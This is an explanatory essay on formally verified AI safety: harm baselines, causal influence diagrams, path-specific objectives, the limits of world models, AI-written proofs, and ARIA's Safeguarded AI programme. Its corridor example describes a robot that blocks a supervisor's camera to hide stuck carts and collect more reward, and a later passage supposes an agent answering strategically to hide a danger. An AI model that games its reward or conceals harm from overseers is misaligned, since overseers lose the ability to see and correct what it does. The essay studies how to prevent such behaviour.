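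Whether an action counts as harm depends on the default action it is compared with. In the paper's example, Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. If her decision is compared with every other action she could have taken, she has harmed him, although most people would say she merely failed to benefit him. The same problem arises with robots. If a robot's default is to stand still, it counts as doing no harm by staying parked in front of a fire exit.

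The definition also needs causal knowledge that a transition function doesn't provide. In the corridor, the transition function gives a 2% chance of a fall without a robot and 1% with either robot. Those figures are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.01. To find out which robot is causing falls, staff would need to look at how the falls happen, for example by checking videos for contact with the robot.

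### Forbidding some ways of succeeding

Some harms come from the way an agent earns its reward. Suppose a supervisor watches a corridor camera and gives the robot 1 point per delivery, minus 2 for each stuck cart she sees. The robot can work carefully, making 7 deliveries with no stuck carts, or it can park a cart in front of the camera and rush, making 10 deliveries and leaving 3 carts stuck out of sight. The first plan scores 7 points and the second scores 10.

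Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, show how to detect this kind of problem. They draw the agent's decision, the relevant parts of its environment and its reward as points, with arrows from cause to effect. Designers can work out from the diagram alone what an agent could have an incentive to observe or control. Here, one path from the robot's driving to the score runs through the carts, and another runs through the camera.

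*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) removes the incentive by counting only the effects that reach the reward along permitted paths. The designer marks the camera's view as off limits and scores every plan as if the camera had the view it would have by default. The rushed plan then gets 10 − 6 = 4 points, so the robot prefers the careful one.

This objective stops the robot from gaining points by blocking the camera but doesn't penalise blocking it, so the robot might still block it by accident. The designer also has to know which causal paths exist and what the score would have been with a clear view. A model can predict every state accurately and still lack this causal information.

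### Is the world too complex to model?

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research priority but says they remain challenging to construct. Critics could argue that no model of a hospital, let alone an economy, will ever be accurate enough for a useful proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee without making it false. They add that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a formal model at least makes its assumptions explicit. Finally, they argue that the most worrying AI systems are those that can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, an accurate enough model must be possible.

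The last reply shows only that an accurate model could exist inside a capable AI, not that people could extract, read or check it. An agent can also do damage with an inaccurate model. For example, a robot is dangerous if its model wrongly predicts that carts never tip.

The reply about uncertainty is right, but a model that accurately represents the uncertainty in a busy ward may leave the verifier able to approve almost nothing, as happened with the cautious guardrail in the bandit test. The approach is therefore more promising for narrow systems. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with some of these, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

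### Can the specification use the model's vocabulary?

A verifier can only check a specification written in terms of the world model's variables. If the model predicts camera images, it has no variable called "injury". Somebody has to specify which images show an injury, and the images might not show an internal injury or a patient who falls an hour later.

One solution is to write the specification in logic but let a neural network decide when a term such as "injured" applies. The proof then also depends on the network's accuracy, and an agent that searches hard for permitted actions may find cases that the network misclassifies. Another option is to read the answer from the world model's internal state, but this raises the problem of eliciting latent knowledge again.

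Dalrymple and colleagues answer that nearly every approach to AI safety needs some statement of what the AI should do. They also suggest using stricter rules that are easier to express. For example, the rule "Never push a loaded cart within two metres of a person" can be written using only positions and weights. It would prevent most of the injuries, but it would also stop the robot from working in a narrow corridor. AI systems can help by drafting specifications and finding cases where two drafts disagree, but people still have to decide which draft matches what they meant.

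### What AI-written proofs change

In *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann recalls HACMS, an American military research programme in which formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by security testers, even aboard a manned helicopter. But such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work, and the amount rose steeply with the size of the system.

This objection is much weaker now, because in 2026 AI systems have written machine-checked proofs of major mathematical theorems and of security properties of working software. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a simple program can check the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that such a checker needs a few hundred lines of code.

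World models and specifications have no equivalent of a proof checker. An AI can write a thousand models of the doorway overnight, but people still need evidence about carts to find out which one has the right tipping risk. Making proofs easier to produce could even make mistakes easier to miss if people treat a valid proof as evidence that the system is safe. Ammann writes that as proof search scales up, trust depends increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will have to audit carefully.

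AI-written proofs therefore help most where an accurate model already exists. A programming language has exact rules, so a proof about a program is fairly reliable, barring hardware faults. No comparable rules describe what happens in a hospital corridor, so AI would make proofs about it easier to produce but not much more trustworthy.

### Could a recovered model fill the role?

One advantage of a model recovered from an agent's choices is that it uses the supervisor's vocabulary, because the supervisor chooses the states and goals in the questions. If "cart on top of a person" is one of the states, the specification can refer to it directly. Experts could also read the resulting table of probabilities, which they can't do with a neural network.

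The main problem is the recovered model's accuracy. Suppose the robot has a failure rate of 4% on goals up to depth 50, and the algorithm recovers a tipping probability of zero. By Richens and colleagues' error bound, the true probability could still be about 4%. A verifier that allowed for this error would block nearly every push near a person. The theorem also doesn't cover permanent harm, and the recovered probabilities don't determine the causal relationships on which counterfactual harm and path-specific objectives depend.

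The agent may also answer strategically, so it would be unwise to certify a robot using only a model derived from that robot's choices.

A recovered model would be safer as an additional source of warnings. The verifier could block a push if either the recovered model or a separately trained model predicts too much risk. If a robot hid a danger, the verifier would still block any push that the separately trained model predicts is too risky. If an honest robot knew of a danger missing from the training data, its recovered model could lead the verifier to block more pushes.

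### Safeguarded AI and related projects

The largest test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, which the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with £59 million in funding and Dalrymple as its director. The programme has since changed direction. It originally aimed to show that AI could control systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. Ammann, who later succeeded Dalrymple, writes that it also aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verified "gatekeeper".

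The programme first dropped its plan to fund specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI systems were improving so fast that they would probably gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. The programme redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for building and checking formal models.

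It then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems and moved its main applications to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page says that AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not be made openly available. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient.

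Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million. Their targets include code on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. Some earlier work on physical systems continues, including a project that models pharmaceutical supply chains. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

ARIA's plans for the tools still include specifications that cap the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing, which is close to limiting counterfactual harm. But funding for applications now goes mainly to software, where the world model is easiest to write.

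*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it together, with a measured error between the two. A verifier could then reason about the symbolic version and update its guarantees as the agent learns. The paper cites early results for parts of this design but presents the full design as a research vision.
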